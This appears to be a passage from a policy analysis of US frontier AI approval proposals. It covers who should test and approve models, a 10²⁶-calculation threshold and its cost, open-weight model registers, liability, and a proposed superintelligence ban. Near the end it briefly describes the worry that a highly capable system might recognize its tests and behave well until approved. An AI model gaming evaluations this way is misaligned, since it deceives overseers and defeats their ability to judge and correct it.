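The main argument for having one office both test and approve models is that the people who run a test know things that can get lost in a report, such as whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken tool. A single office might also act faster if a model is days from release.

Developers currently let the institute see unreleased models with reduced safeguards, partly because it can't use its findings to block their release. If the institute could block releases, developers might offer less access and dispute every unfavourable result. The institute might also hesitate to admit that a test was flawed after using it to keep a product off the market.

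The institute's mandate also creates a conflict, because it has instructions to help American AI spread and to resist foreign regulation. An official with those duties shouldn't also decide whether an American company's most valuable product is too dangerous to sell. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since Congress had given it the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics thought that promotion had weakened its safety work, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two.

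The institute should probably design the tests, run or check them, and publish how uncertain the results are, while someone else sets the acceptable risk and makes the decision, with written reasons. Thomas's plan only partly separates these roles. The section of the institute that tests models would become the supervisor, though it would be separated from the staff who write NIST's standards.

### Small developers and open-weight models

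Large developers have said they want regulation, which makes some of their competitors suspicious, because safety rules could end up protecting the companies that helped write them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, as Axios points out, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

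Thomas replies that the rules should apply only to developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. A rough estimate supports him on cost. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

- computing time: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours
- rental cost: 69 million × $2 = about $139 million

A $5 million review would add less than 4 percent to that. A company that adapts someone else's model to repair hospital software would be far below the limit.

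Delay may do more harm than the fee, though. A startup with one product suffers more from a month's wait than Google does. The threshold will also become less accurate as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Thomas accepts this and would have the supervisor, not the industry, replace the threshold with a test of capabilities. The institute's hacking and biology tests are obvious candidates, but a developer would then need some testing to find out whether it needed the full review.

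Open-weight models are a harder problem because a foreign developer has little reason to apply for American approval. Thomas would put the duty on companies that use the models in the United States. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Companies could use only registered models and would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards.

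Such a register would suit the institute, which already downloads and tests Chinese models without the developers' help. It could make companies' use of open models safer. A hospital, for example, could look up a model before buying an agent built on it. But a criminal gang would ignore the register, so it might do little about deliberate misuse, the danger that the institute's hacking and biology tests focus on.

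### Those who want no approval regime, and those who want a ban

Some people who take AI's risks seriously still don't want a regulator with power over releases. The think tank IFP wants early policies on automated AI research to avoid "establishing a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused". It proposes, among other things, that frontier companies share information about how far AI is automating their research. There is some support for this worry from summer 2026, when officials shut down products for reasons that outsiders still can't check.

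They also weaken it, because the government did this without an approval law. Officials can still intervene without a regulator, but they may do so through export controls or private pressure, with fewer rules and less chance of appeal.

Another alternative is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. Liability gives a developer a reason to test carefully without anyone having to approve the result. It works best for harms a company can afford. A developer couldn't compensate for thousands of deaths from a weapon, and the victims' families might never prove that its model had helped. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who criticized the accord, wants both strong liability and regulation.

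Others think that approval would allow too much. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (September 2026), three AI governance groups called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go further. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain traits that the bill treats as precursors, as Reason reported in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law.

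Supporters of a ban argue that a system much more capable than its testers might recognize their tests and behave well until they had approved it. Better benchmarks might not solve that, and one wrong approval could be impossible to reverse. Opponents usually reply that a ban would also give up the benefits of such systems, and that a ban in one country could let developers in another take the lead.

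A ban would also require tests, because someone would have to establish whether a system had the forbidden traits. The result could determine whether its developer had broken the law. The institute could help design those tests, but a developer accused of building a banned system would want to dispute their details in court. Vague definitions would be a problem, as the title of Reason's article suggests. A precursor trait defined broadly enough to cover every dangerous system might also cover the agent that repairs the hospital's software.
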